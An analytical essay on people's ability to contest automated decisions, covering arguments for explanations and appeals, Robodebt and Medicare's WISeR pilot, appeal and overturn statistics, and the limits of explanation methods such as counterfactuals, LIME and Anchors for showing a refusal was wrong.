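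Vredenburgh bases her argument on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules, plan to meet them and get mistakes corrected. This interest matters most where other people hold power and nobody can realistically opt out, as with the welfare system or, in many societies, the credit market. People who don't know the rules can't do any of these things properly, so she concludes that the deciding body owes them an explanation.

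To challenge a decision, people may need an explanation of it as well as evidence that something went wrong. Vredenburgh gives the case of Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom several employers turned down for low-skilled jobs after personality tests. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer, and to make sense of the score they would have needed to know what the test was for and why the employer thought it relevant.

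Vredenburgh would require the deciding body to describe the main rules and the reasons for them, but not to give a full account of the computation. Experts would help people use that information free of charge. She cites Robodebt, where people could spot their own false debts once campaigners had publicised the averaging method. Where the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm, she would forbid systems so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply.

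In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) doubts that automated systems can give explanations that would serve these purposes, and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes. Outcomes are often easier to check than explanations, and checking them can reveal discrimination that no single applicant would notice. But an applicant who learns that 5% of refusals are wrong still doesn't know whether her own refusal is one of them.

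Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, thinks decision-making bodies owe explanations mainly to the public. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), he argues that AI increases some people's power over others, and that good results alone do not justify power. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it, a right he thinks comes from the community's authorisation.

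Lazar illustrates the need for publicity with a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. When someone orders you to pick up litter, you cannot tell whether he is a constable or an impostor. Lazar thinks the town has therefore failed to give even the real constables any authority. In the same way, if citizens cannot check how an agency uses an automated system, they cannot tell whether the agency is using the power they gave it or some other power.

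Lazar considers an explanation good enough if a reasonably competent citizen could use it to judge whether the system is legitimate. It should show which rules the system applies, what data it uses, whether a tiny change in the data would reverse the result, and who is responsible. The deciding body need not explain every decision in advance, and the affected person need not understand the decision about her. But Lazar also holds that legitimate power requires giving people a chance to see the evidence and defend themselves, so an agency could not satisfy him with a published audit alone.

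Vredenburgh and Lazar ask when power is justified. Whether people accept it is a separate question, which Abiri (2026) addresses in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. He argues that the public may reject even a system that is accurate and built with good intentions if people cannot see who made the rules or get a decision reconsidered. He relies on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the procedure seems fair. Huq notes that later researchers have challenged some of the evidence that fair treatment makes people more law-abiding. Acceptance is also a risky goal for an appeal system, because an agency could achieve it by listening politely without changing any decisions.

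### Huq's case for a better machine

Huq argues against a right to have a person make or review each decision. He says models usually make fewer mistakes than people when there are many past cases to learn from and a clear outcome to predict, so human review may add more errors than it removes. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more discretion. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Other studies found that predictions usually became less accurate when probation officers overrode a risk score.

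Huq also objects to limiting review to people who complain. He expects wealth and education to influence who appeals, and some appellants to lie. A wrongly granted benefit might have gone to someone in greater need, and a wrong decision to release a defendant can lead to a violent crime. If the law lists exactly which facts count, an appellant's other reasons are irrelevant. Huq would rather improve the model, which helps everyone, including those who never appeal. He proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would require at least that the model not rely on flawed data and that it meet industry standards.

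The worked example gives him some support. If better data cut wrong refusals from 500 to 200, the agency would make fewer errors than with appeals alone, which left 278. Adding appeals at the same rates would then reduce the errors to about 141. But if the improved model made only 50 mistakes in 10,000 refusals, the same appeals would raise the total to about 73, because reviewers would overturn more correct refusals than wrong ones. Below about 92 mistakes, appeals would add errors overall, so the agency would need better reviewers or a reason other than accuracy for holding appeals.

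Huq's evidence is less convincing about appeals. Federal judges gained discretion over every sentence, and probation officers overrode scores on their own judgement. Both situations are closer to reviewing everyone's case than to hearing appeals from people who know that something is wrong. Huq also concedes that differences between sentences do not by themselves prove that the sentences are worse.

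Huq's point about fixed lists of facts does not account for cases where one of the facts is false. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She needed someone to correct the record, not an exception to the rule. Huq accepts that such cases are troubling and that agencies may have a financial reason not to correct bad records, but he would still put the money into improving the system.

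Institutions can improve their automated systems and also let people appeal individual decisions. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a report on a workshop of officials, engineers and lawyers, notes that a single challenge can expose an error that affects many people. Deanna Amato's case exposed such an error in Robodebt.

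Much of Huq's argument is also compatible with appeals, because he objects specifically to human review, and an appeal could send new evidence to a more thorough program. Adam-Prassl (2026), in a paper also called *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, but concludes that the law needs other ways to protect human agency.

Huq excluded decisions with an ethical element, which he did not expect machines to make well in the foreseeable future. Language models can now write plausible reasoning about ethical questions, so someone making his argument today might apply it more widely. That would conflict with *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023), which argues that the faults of human decision-makers do not justify handing decisions to machines, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral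 considerations.

### Are machines held to a higher standard?

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of opaque algorithms often apply a double standard. Nobody can inspect the brain activity behind a judge's ruling. Judges give reasons, but people are not always aware of what influenced them, and they may find their reasons after reaching a conclusion. If the law accepts such reasons from a judge, Zerilli and colleagues see no good reason to demand a model's inner workings. That demand could also rule out a model that makes better decisions than the judge.

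They are right about the inner workings, but most of the arguments for contestability are compatible with this. Waldron asks tribunals to give reasons that respond to the evidence, and a court can assess those reasons without knowing what went on in the judge's head. Vredenburgh says that her argument applies to any opaque bureaucracy, whether or not it uses software.

Legal systems let people appeal against judges' decisions partly because judges make mistakes and do not always notice them. Exempting automated decisions from appeal would therefore give software more trust than judges get.

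There are also reasons to check software more closely than human officials in some respects. A harsh judge affects only the people who come before her, and other judges may be lenient, but when many courts use the same program, they can all repeat the same mistake. Software can also give one person more influence than any official working alone has ever had. Lazar notes that the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

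### Cost, gaming and appeals for the articulate

Every hearing uses money that the agency could spend on something else. Henry Friendly, an American judge whom Huq quotes, warned that at some point another safeguard costs more than it is worth. Reviewing only the refusals that people appeal keeps the cost down. If a review takes two hours, the 775 appeals in the worked example take 1,550 hours, while reviewing every refusal would take 20,000. Software can also speed up appeals. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment claims, which would cut the time for each from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would check and sign each ruling, so the savings depend on how carefully the referee checks.

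Delay can do more harm than the cost of the hearing. Someone who wins her benefit back after a year may already have lost her home. An agency can often avoid this by continuing to pay until it has decided the appeal, and recovering the money later if the appeal fails. This works poorly where the money would be hard to recover, and the equivalent in a bail case, releasing the defendant during the appeal, may be dangerous.

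People might also game the system. If a tax authority publishes the exact pattern that triggers an investigation, fraudsters will avoid it. But a person can usually defend herself without knowing what triggered the investigation, as long as she knows the accusation and the evidence. Where people need to know how to qualify in future, Vredenburgh suggests explaining what causes good outcomes instead of which proxies the model uses. A borrower who learns to reduce her debts becomes a better risk, which may not be true if she only learns a trick for raising her score. This approach fails with the many models whose scores aren't based on the real causes.

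Dishonest appeals are a separate problem. In the worked example, appeals stop reducing errors once about 28% of the people who were rightly refused decide to appeal. Even if only 5% of them did, appeals would stop reducing errors if false documents fooled the reviewers more than 57% of the time. Appeals can therefore still reduce errors despite a fair amount of dishonesty, but an agency that makes appealing easier also has to check the evidence people send.

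Appeals may also mainly help people who are good at making them. Suppose half of the 500 wrongly refused applicants are confident with forms and 90% of them appeal, while only 30% of the other half do. The overall appeal rate is still 60%, and total errors still fall to 278. But about 183 of the 230 remaining wrongful refusals are in the less confident half. Both groups are better off than they would be without appeals, but the gap between them is much wider. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for a related division, in which the well-off get human attention and everyone else gets automated approximations.

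Vredenburgh proposes free advisers. She cites Indiana, which automated its welfare applications and sent people notices that read only "failure to cooperate". Claimants no longer had a caseworker they could call to find out which document or signature was missing. Free advisers cost money and will not reach everyone. A deciding body can help the rest by checking other people's cases for the same mistake after a successful appeal. If the Australian department had done this, it would also have helped people who never appealed.

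## What does an appeal need in order to work, and who uses it?

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, was among the first to ask what an appeal needs when software has made the decision. Her 2008 article *Technological Due Process* describes how programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that were not in any law. Appeal hearings mostly deal with disputed facts, so a patient could have proved every fact about her income and still lost, unless the hearing officer thought to compare the program with the law.

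Appeals can also fail at other points, and *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five. A person may get no reason for the decision, or one she cannot check. She may have evidence but no tribunal to take it to, or a tribunal with no standard for deciding who is right. Or she may win, but nobody corrects the record. Stewart thinks researchers and regulators have concentrated on the missing reason and neglected the rest.

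### Notice and reasons

A person cannot appeal against a decision she has not heard of, and some Michigan claimants learned of the decisions against them only when the state took their tax refunds. It also helps to know that software was involved, because her adviser can then ask which records the program compared and whether other people got the same result. A 2024 memorandum required American federal agencies to tell people when AI was involved and to offer them a chance to opt out, human review and an appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the appeal but dropped the notice and the opt-out, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026).

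Under North Carolina policy, state agencies must notify people whom AI may affect, but the policy expressly creates no enforceable right. Gaikwad and colleagues therefore distinguish a duty that an agency owes to its superiors from a right that a person can invoke. An agency that forgets to notify someone has broken state policy, but the policy gives that person no claim against the agency.

The reasons given for a decision have to be specific enough to dispute, and those in the Robodebt letters were not. Citron proposed that every system keep an audit trail of the facts and rules it applied at each step, so that the agency could include them in its letter.

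American health insurers often record only vague reasons for refusing claims. In 2024, insurers selling plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people who buy their own cover, classed 36% of their reasons for refusing in-network claims as "Other". They classed another 25% as administrative, which includes duplicate claims and missing information, and only 5% as lack of medical need. These figures come from *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy research organisation. Insurers report these categories for government statistics, and their letters to patients may be more informative.

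### Getting hold of the evidence

Houston's school district used a private company's model to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores, and used these ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. The company kept its code secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge ruled that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their ratings. The district then settled.

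Stewart argues, based on 168 legal disputes over algorithms, that access to evidence matters more than an explanation. Among the disputes that had ended, people with access to at least some evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without it succeeded in 1 of 11. A detailed explanation did not seem to make up for missing evidence, since all four people who had only an explanation lost.

The contrast probably exaggerates what access achieves. Stewart coded all the cases alone, and counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is easier for people with strong cases. Government agencies and well-funded organisations brought 85 of the resolved cases and had evidence in every one, so good lawyers may account for both the evidence and the victories. Stewart accepts that the pattern almost certainly reflects which cases people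 bring, and does not claim that evidence caused the wins. Evidence did not help in six cases against American internet platforms, because Section 230, a federal law, shields them from liability for much of what their users post.

Stewart would let people gather evidence without a lawsuit. After an adverse decision, a person would get up to 50 tries on a test copy of the software, altering details to see how the result changed. In Stewart's example, a hiring program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71, so the employer has to explain why the year matters. One job applicant has already done something like this by hand. After the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected her, she sent the same application with a later date of birth and got an interview. In 2023 the company paid $365,000 to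 settle the resulting case with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

Experiments like Maria's can reveal that a score depends on something it should ignore. They would not have helped a parent whom HMRC had wrongly recorded as an emigrant, because the software was working as designed from an incomplete travel record. A company could also make the test copy behave better than the real one, as some carmakers did to cheat in emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators make unannounced checks to catch this.

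### Deadlines and harm in the meantime

Kaminski and Urban compare four existing schemes for contesting decisions by companies, which differ in whether the law specifies the steps for objecting and whether it specifies valid grounds. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest some automated decisions but leaves both the steps and the grounds largely open. Europe's "right to be forgotten" provides grounds, such as a search result about someone no longer being relevant, but mostly lets the search engine design the procedure. American copyright law sets out the exact steps for an online platform to follow when someone complains about an upload and the uploader objects, but does not require the platform to decide who is right. The Fair Credit Billing Act, which covers disputed credit card charges in the United States, specifies both the steps and the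 grounds.

Under that Act, a cardholder has 60 days to object in writing. The card company must acknowledge the objection within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until then it may not collect the disputed sum or report it as overdue, so it has a reason to decide quickly. Under the copyright procedure, the uploader has to wait instead, because the platform takes the material down first and restores it 10 to 14 working days after the uploader objects, unless the person who complained goes to court.

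In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before an agency cuts off welfare payments. It did not extend that protection to disability benefits in *Mathews*. The Contrarian also cites a 1988 federal statute on computer matching that requires an agency to verify a match and let the person respond before it stops a benefit.

An appeal can succeed too late to help the person who made it. Omega Young, who had cancer, missed an appointment because she was in hospital. Indiana's automated welfare system then cut off her benefits, and her appeal succeeded the day after she died.

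### Medicare's WISeR programme

In health care there may be no payment to continue during an appeal, because the disputed treatment has not begun. On 1 January 2026 Medicare, the American public insurance for older and disabled people, launched a six-year trial called WISeR in six states. It covers 13 treatments the government considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain. Doctors who want assurance that Medicare will pay must get approval beforehand, which is called *prior authorization*. Six technology companies use AI to handle the requests. A clinician must review every refusal, according to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare.

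A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician, but the company that refused it decides again. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), she can appeal only after providing the treatment and submitting a claim for it. Before treating the patient, she has to warn them that Medicare may not pay. A patient who cannot risk having to pay the bill therefore has no way to get an independent decision on the refusal.

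The companies receive a share of the savings from their refusals, but CMS pays them nothing for a refusal that a resubmission or an appeal reverses. CMS regards this as a safeguard, and it also audits the companies' decisions. However, a wrong refusal that nobody contests can earn a company as much as a correct one unless an audit catches it. EFF, a digital rights group that obtained about 1,000 pages of CMS records by suing the agency, found that a poor quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5–10%.

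According to the records, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one refused more than it approved. The companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. CMS asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. In Texas, the companies approved 62% of requests initially and 84% after human review. The Washington Post reported these figures from EFF's lawsuit, and the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) repeats them. If both percentages cover the same requests, human review reversed more than half of the initial refusals.

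Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, used to drive two and a half hours to a clinic each quarter for a spinal injection. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that under WISeR he had to make the trip twice for one injection, and that he did not go when the clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill in a form. Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* reports that contesting a refusal can take doctors in Washington State weeks.

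In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% compared with states outside the trial, and the other listed treatments fell by 19.5%. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, says in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) that they cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Appeal statistics cannot be used to find out either, because patients who give up on a treatment never get as far as being able to appeal. In July 2026 Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end the programme (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026).

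### The reviewer and the remedy

About half of Medicare's members are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. If one of these insurers refuses a treatment and upholds its refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Marketplace plans and privately managed Medicaid plans have no such automatic referral. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers reverse more of their own refusals than these other plans do, and that the federal health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes them examine cases more carefully. The plans also serve different patients under different rules, so the referral may not fully explain the difference.

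Automatic referral also helps patients who don't know about it. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of people with marketplace plans knew they had a right to an outside appeal, compared with 58% of people on Medicare. Marketplace members took only about 4% of their failed appeals to an outside reviewer in 2024.

The reviewer also needs a published standard to apply. Under WISeR, Medicare's coverage criteria are public, so a doctor can point to the criterion her patient meets. Stewart contrasts this with appeals at social media companies, where reviewers have no published standards or precedents and can decide almost as they please. Citron was more worried about reviewers who trust the computer too much. She wanted agencies to warn hearing officers about automation bias and require them to explain in detail why they relied on the computer's output.

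Correcting a single decision can be hard. If one of the Houston teachers had proved that her score was wrong, the district might not have corrected it promptly, because rerunning the model could have changed every other teacher's score. That may be a good technical reason for delay, but a dismissed teacher would still have been out of a job after proving her score was wrong.

A fault in the program can affect many people, so the repair has to reach more than the person who appealed. Citron argues that courts should consider those other people when they decide what a fair hearing requires. A $20,000 expert witness makes no sense in a dispute over $500, but may be worth paying for if the same fault has cost 1,000 people $500 each. A tribunal's ruling may cover only one case, as with Robodebt, so the body that made the original decision has to record why each appeal succeeded in order to find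 the other people affected.

### How many people appeal

HealthCare.gov insurers refused about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and members appealed at least 262,982 of them, or about 3 in 1,000. The insurers changed their decision in roughly a third of the appeals, so appeals altered about one refusal in 1,000. Many of the refusals were probably clerical, and patients had no reason to appeal them. But the claims were for care that patients had already received, so some of the other refusals will have left people with a bill.

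People contest refusals of prior authorization more often. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of them in 2024, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals they reconsidered, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. For 2025, large insurers in three markets had to publish their overturn rates, but not how many appeals they received.

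Britain's Social Security and Child Support Tribunal hears appeals about benefits. Officials still make most of the decisions it reviews, so its figures are only a point of comparison for automated decisions. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that in the quarter to June 2026 the tribunal found for the claimant in 60% of the cases it cleared at a hearing, and in 67% of those about Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit. The average case was 37 weeks old when the tribunal closed it, and about 129,000 cases were still open, 63% more than a year earlier.

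| | Period | Refusals appealed | Appeals that changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov plans, claims after treatment | 2024 | 0.3% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, six large insurers, prior authorization | 2025 | not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, large insurers, prior authorization | 2025 | not published | 47% |
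| HealthCare.gov plans, large insurers, prior authorization | 2025 | not published | 43% |
| Personal Independence Payment, tribunal hearings | April–June 2026 | – | 67% |

The later Medicare Advantage figure covers only standard requests at the largest companies, and KFF weighted it by membership, so comparing it with the earlier figure does not show that insurers became stricter about appeals in 2025.

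### What the overturn rate leaves out

The 80.7% figure covers only refusals that were appealed, so it is not the share of all refusals that were wrong. Plaintiffs in a 2023 class action against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, confused these two rates when they criticized nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need nursing care. They put the program's error rate at 90% because appeals had reversed about 90% of the refusals that patients contested, but they also put the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2%. UnitedHealth denies using the program to decide coverage.

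The Medicare Advantage figures for 2024 show how little an overturn rate can establish about the share of all refusals that were wrong. Out of every 1,000 refusals, people appealed 115, and the insurers reversed 93 of these and upheld 22. Nobody re-examined the other 885, so the share of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all 885 were correct, to 97.8%, if all were wrong. Neither extreme is likely, and the true share is probably well below the 80.7% overturn rate, since people with good cases are more likely to appeal. To find it, someone would have to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

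Even the 93 refusals that were reversed may not all have been mistakes. KFF points out that a doctor may have left a document out of the original request, in which case the refusal was correct given what the insurer had. In 2025 Centene reversed more than 90% of the Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed, while Kaiser Permanente reversed 40%. Centene's rate may be higher because it made more mistakes or because it concedes doubtful cases more readily.

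The British disability figures have the same problem. The 67% covers only people who had asked the department to reconsider, lost, appealed and kept going until the hearing. Tribunal hearings have overturned only about 3% of all initial decisions on the benefit, according to the government's statistics, *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). That figure understates the error rate, because it leaves out mistakes that the department corrected before a hearing and mistakes that nobody challenged.

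A low number of appeals is equally poor evidence that people are satisfied. In a KFF survey, only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal. Some of the rest will have solved the problem with a phone call. Others may have been too ill to appeal, or decided that an $80 bill was not worth an afternoon of paperwork. In the same survey, 51% of people were unsure whether they had a right to appeal to someone outside their insurance company.

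### How people judge appeal procedures

People may also stay away because they don't expect a fair hearing. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), a large online experiment on content moderation, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios compared several forms of appeal against an unfavourable decision with having no appeal. None of the designs made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or gave users a greater feeling of control. When users wrote appeals, they disputed the decision itself, but also the rules behind it, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency, and an appeal that can only reverse one decision does not resolve those wider complaints.

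In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues studied what kind of review people want by asking participants to choose repeatedly between procedures that differed in who reviewed the decision, how the review worked and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They rated human review with participation as the fairest, partly because it seemed most likely to produce the result they wanted. These preferences do not show that a human reviewer would be more accurate.

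In 2023, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people to judge a hypothetical loan decision. The descriptions varied in whether the bank explained its decision, had a person oversee the system and allowed an appeal. Explanations improved people's opinion of the information they got, and being able to appeal improved their opinion of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect. Her later work, collected in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), did find that human involvement made decisions seem fairer. It mattered who the decision-maker was, what type of model the organisation used and where its data came from.

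The Facebook and loan experiments may have had different results because people already had opinions about Facebook, whereas the bank was imaginary. All these experiments measured what people thought of a procedure, not whether it corrected mistakes.

Yurrita Semperena also interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. The interviews suggested that contesting a decision is cooperative work and that people depend on front-line officials and outside helpers to do it. If the organization that made the decision offers only an online form, people have to find that help themselves.

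### Challenges on behalf of many people

About 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho got that kind of help from a class action, a lawsuit that a few people bring for everyone in the same position. The state had changed the formula that set their care budgets, and some budgets fell sharply. It called the formula a trade secret until a court ordered the state to disclose it. The claimants' lawyers then discovered that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of the records and built the formula from badly flawed data. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held the budget system unconstitutional. One person disputing her own budget would have struggled to pay for that investigation.

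A class action works best when everyone has suffered from the same fault, such as a wrong formula, rather than from thousands of unrelated errors in their files. It is also slow; the court approved the final Robodebt settlement eleven years after the scheme began. Stewart found one dispute that people won without any access to evidence. In 2021 California's unemployment agency locked large numbers of claimants out of their accounts to fight fraud, and public protest and pressure from legislators led it to reverse the lockouts.

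Ombudsmen can examine an agency's files without the expense of a lawsuit, and can investigate a practice as well as a single complaint. In most countries they can recommend a remedy but cannot order one. The Dutch ombudsman reported on the childcare benefit cases two years before the courts changed their approach, and Australia's ombudsman did not stop Robodebt.

Audits examine a system's results across many people. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, which compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Gaikwad and colleagues cite research finding that the law set a procedure for employers to follow and left any correction to other mechanisms.

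Governments have also begun to publish registers of the AI systems they use. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a study that describes Canada's federal AI register as making systems visible without giving people a way to contest them. They suggest judging any such instrument by whether it identifies who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain and who has the authority to correct the result. A list of systems helps with the first two at most. It may still be useful to a lawyer or journalist who did not know a system existed.

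Registers may even make matters worse if they win public trust before people can challenge decisions. Gaikwad and colleagues call this "legitimacy before protection" and present it as a risk that still needs testing. A government could easily add a complaints office and a responsible official to each register entry, but the affected person would still need a legal right to make that official respond.

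## Does an explanation give people grounds to challenge a decision?

An applicant with a right of appeal still has to say what is wrong with the decision. Researchers in *explainable AI* build tools that describe how a model arrives at its outputs, and many hope these explanations will help people challenge decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the most common tools give people few grounds for challenging a decision.

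### Three explanations of a refused loan

Freiesleben and colleagues tested the tools on German Credit, a standard research dataset. It covers 1,000 borrowers, 700 of them good risks and 300 bad. They trained a *decision tree*, a model that sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, on facts such as the size and length of the loan. The tree rejected an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks.

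A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the applicant's details that would have produced a different result. To find one, the software changed one fact at a time, ran each altered application through the tree, and picked the approved application closest to the original. The applicant would have got the loan by asking for 1,382 marks, 38 more than they did.

*LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) generates many hypothetical applicants who differ slightly from the real one and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those predictions. Each weight shows whether a fact raises or lowers the prediction for similar applicants. The weight on the loan amount was positive (0.0614), so here too asking for a larger loan improved the applicant's chances.

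*Anchors* searches for a short list of conditions that is enough to settle the result. The software holds those conditions fixed, varies everything else, and keeps the list if the result almost never changes. In the same data, Freiesleben and colleagues found that a low bank balance combined with a loan of 32 months or more was an anchor for another applicant's refusal. They used a simpler decision tree, which rejected all 83 past borrowers who met both conditions.

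Explanations like these can conflict with common sense. Most people expect two nearly identical applicants to get the same answer, and few expect a bank to prefer the larger loan request. Such expectations are sometimes wrong, since a bank may properly lend to someone of 18 and refuse someone of 17. In this case people would have been right to be suspicious, because the tree was a bad model. It classified 68% of the test borrowers correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70% of them. Even so, a bad model can be right to refuse a particular applicant.

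### What makes a refusal wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the deciding body's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so the *normatively correct* decision is to approve an applicant who would repay and reject one who would not. On the day of the application, nobody can know which decision that is.

The bank therefore relies on facts about the applicant, x, such as income and existing debts. Let p(x) be the true probability that an applicant with those facts repays. The bank chooses a threshold, τ, according to how much risk it will accept. The *epistemically correct* decision, the one the available facts support, is to lend (d(x) = 1) if p(x) > τ and to refuse (d(x) = 0) otherwise.

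The bank does not know p(x) either. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and a record of the applicant, x̃, which may contain mistakes. Its *actual decision* is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a bank requires an 80% chance of repayment. A woman applies, and 85% of people with her details repay, but the model estimates her chance at 76% and the bank refuses her. The refusal is epistemically incorrect because the estimate was wrongly below the threshold, but it is still normatively correct if she would have lost her job and defaulted. The bank also refuses a man whose details give him a true 70% chance. If he would have repaid, his refusal is epistemically correct, because the bank followed the evidence, but normatively incorrect, because it turned away a good borrower.

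A decision d̂(x̃) is normatively contestable if it differs from d∗(i), and epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x). Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker levels, which concern people whose details differ only slightly from the applicant's. The table lists the levels from the strongest ground for a challenge to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
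| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges what the person would actually do | Overlooked facts that outweigh the rest |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one the person's true details support | Wrong data, predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly for someone with similar details | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with common sense |
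| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for someone with similar details | A LIME weight that conflicts with common sense |

Freiesleben and colleagues take a narrow view, considering only whether one decision should change. Moreira and colleagues also count risk analysis and accountability as purposes of contestability, and they score whole systems from 0 to 1 on properties such as traceability and ease of complaint. Holding a bank to its own aims suits disputes that end in negotiation, as most do, because the bank can hardly reject its own standard. It doesn't help people who object to the standard itself, such as the Dutch parents who had to repay a whole year's allowance over a missing receipt.

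### Why a strange explanation can leave the refusal standing

In an artificial example from the paper, each applicant has one score, x, between 0 and 1, which equals their true chance of repaying a loan. The bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5, so everyone with a score above 0.5 should get a loan. But the bank's faulty model estimates the chance as 2x for scores below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest. The bank therefore approves people with scores between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses everyone else, including those most likely to repay.

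An applicant with a score of 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is correctly refused. Her counterfactual is a score of 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52 and the model approves. She may reasonably object that the two scores are too close to deserve different answers. She is right, but the error is the approval at 0.26. If the bank corrected its model, she would still be refused, and an applicant with a score of 0.26 would be refused too.

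The same model wrongly refuses someone with a score of 0.8, whose nearest approved neighbour, at 0.74, is exactly as far away as in the correct refusal. The size of the change therefore does not distinguish the wrongful refusal from the correct one. When two people who should get the same answer get different ones, exactly one answer is wrong, but the counterfactual does not show which. In the German data, the mistake could be the refusal at 1,344 marks or the approval at 1,382.

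LIME has the same problem. At a score of 0.6, the model correctly approves the applicant, and the LIME weight is −2, as though a better score made repayment less likely. At 0.8, the model wrongly refuses the applicant, and the weight is again −2. The two applicants would receive identical explanations, although only the first decision was right. Even the conclusion that the model is inaccurate at some nearby score holds only if LIME's weighted sum fits the model closely.

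Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate Anchors with an applicant who was approved with a score of 0.55. The anchor for the approval is "any score from about 0.25 to 0.75", which conflicts with the correct rule that scores below 0.5 mean refusal. The conflict reveals wrong approvals at scores of 0.49 and below, but this applicant's approval is correct.

This last result holds only if the rule doesn't cover the applicant. If a correct rule requires approval for anyone who meets certain conditions, and she meets them, then refusing her is wrong and she doesn't need the anchor to prove it. Lending has few such rules, because heavy debts can outweigh even a very high salary, but benefits law consists largely of them. A parent who meets the statutory conditions for Child Benefit can show that a refusal is wrong without any explanation of the software.

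Explanation methods also may not describe the model at all. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several popular methods, including the family that LIME belongs to, can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions.

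### Evidence that should change the decision

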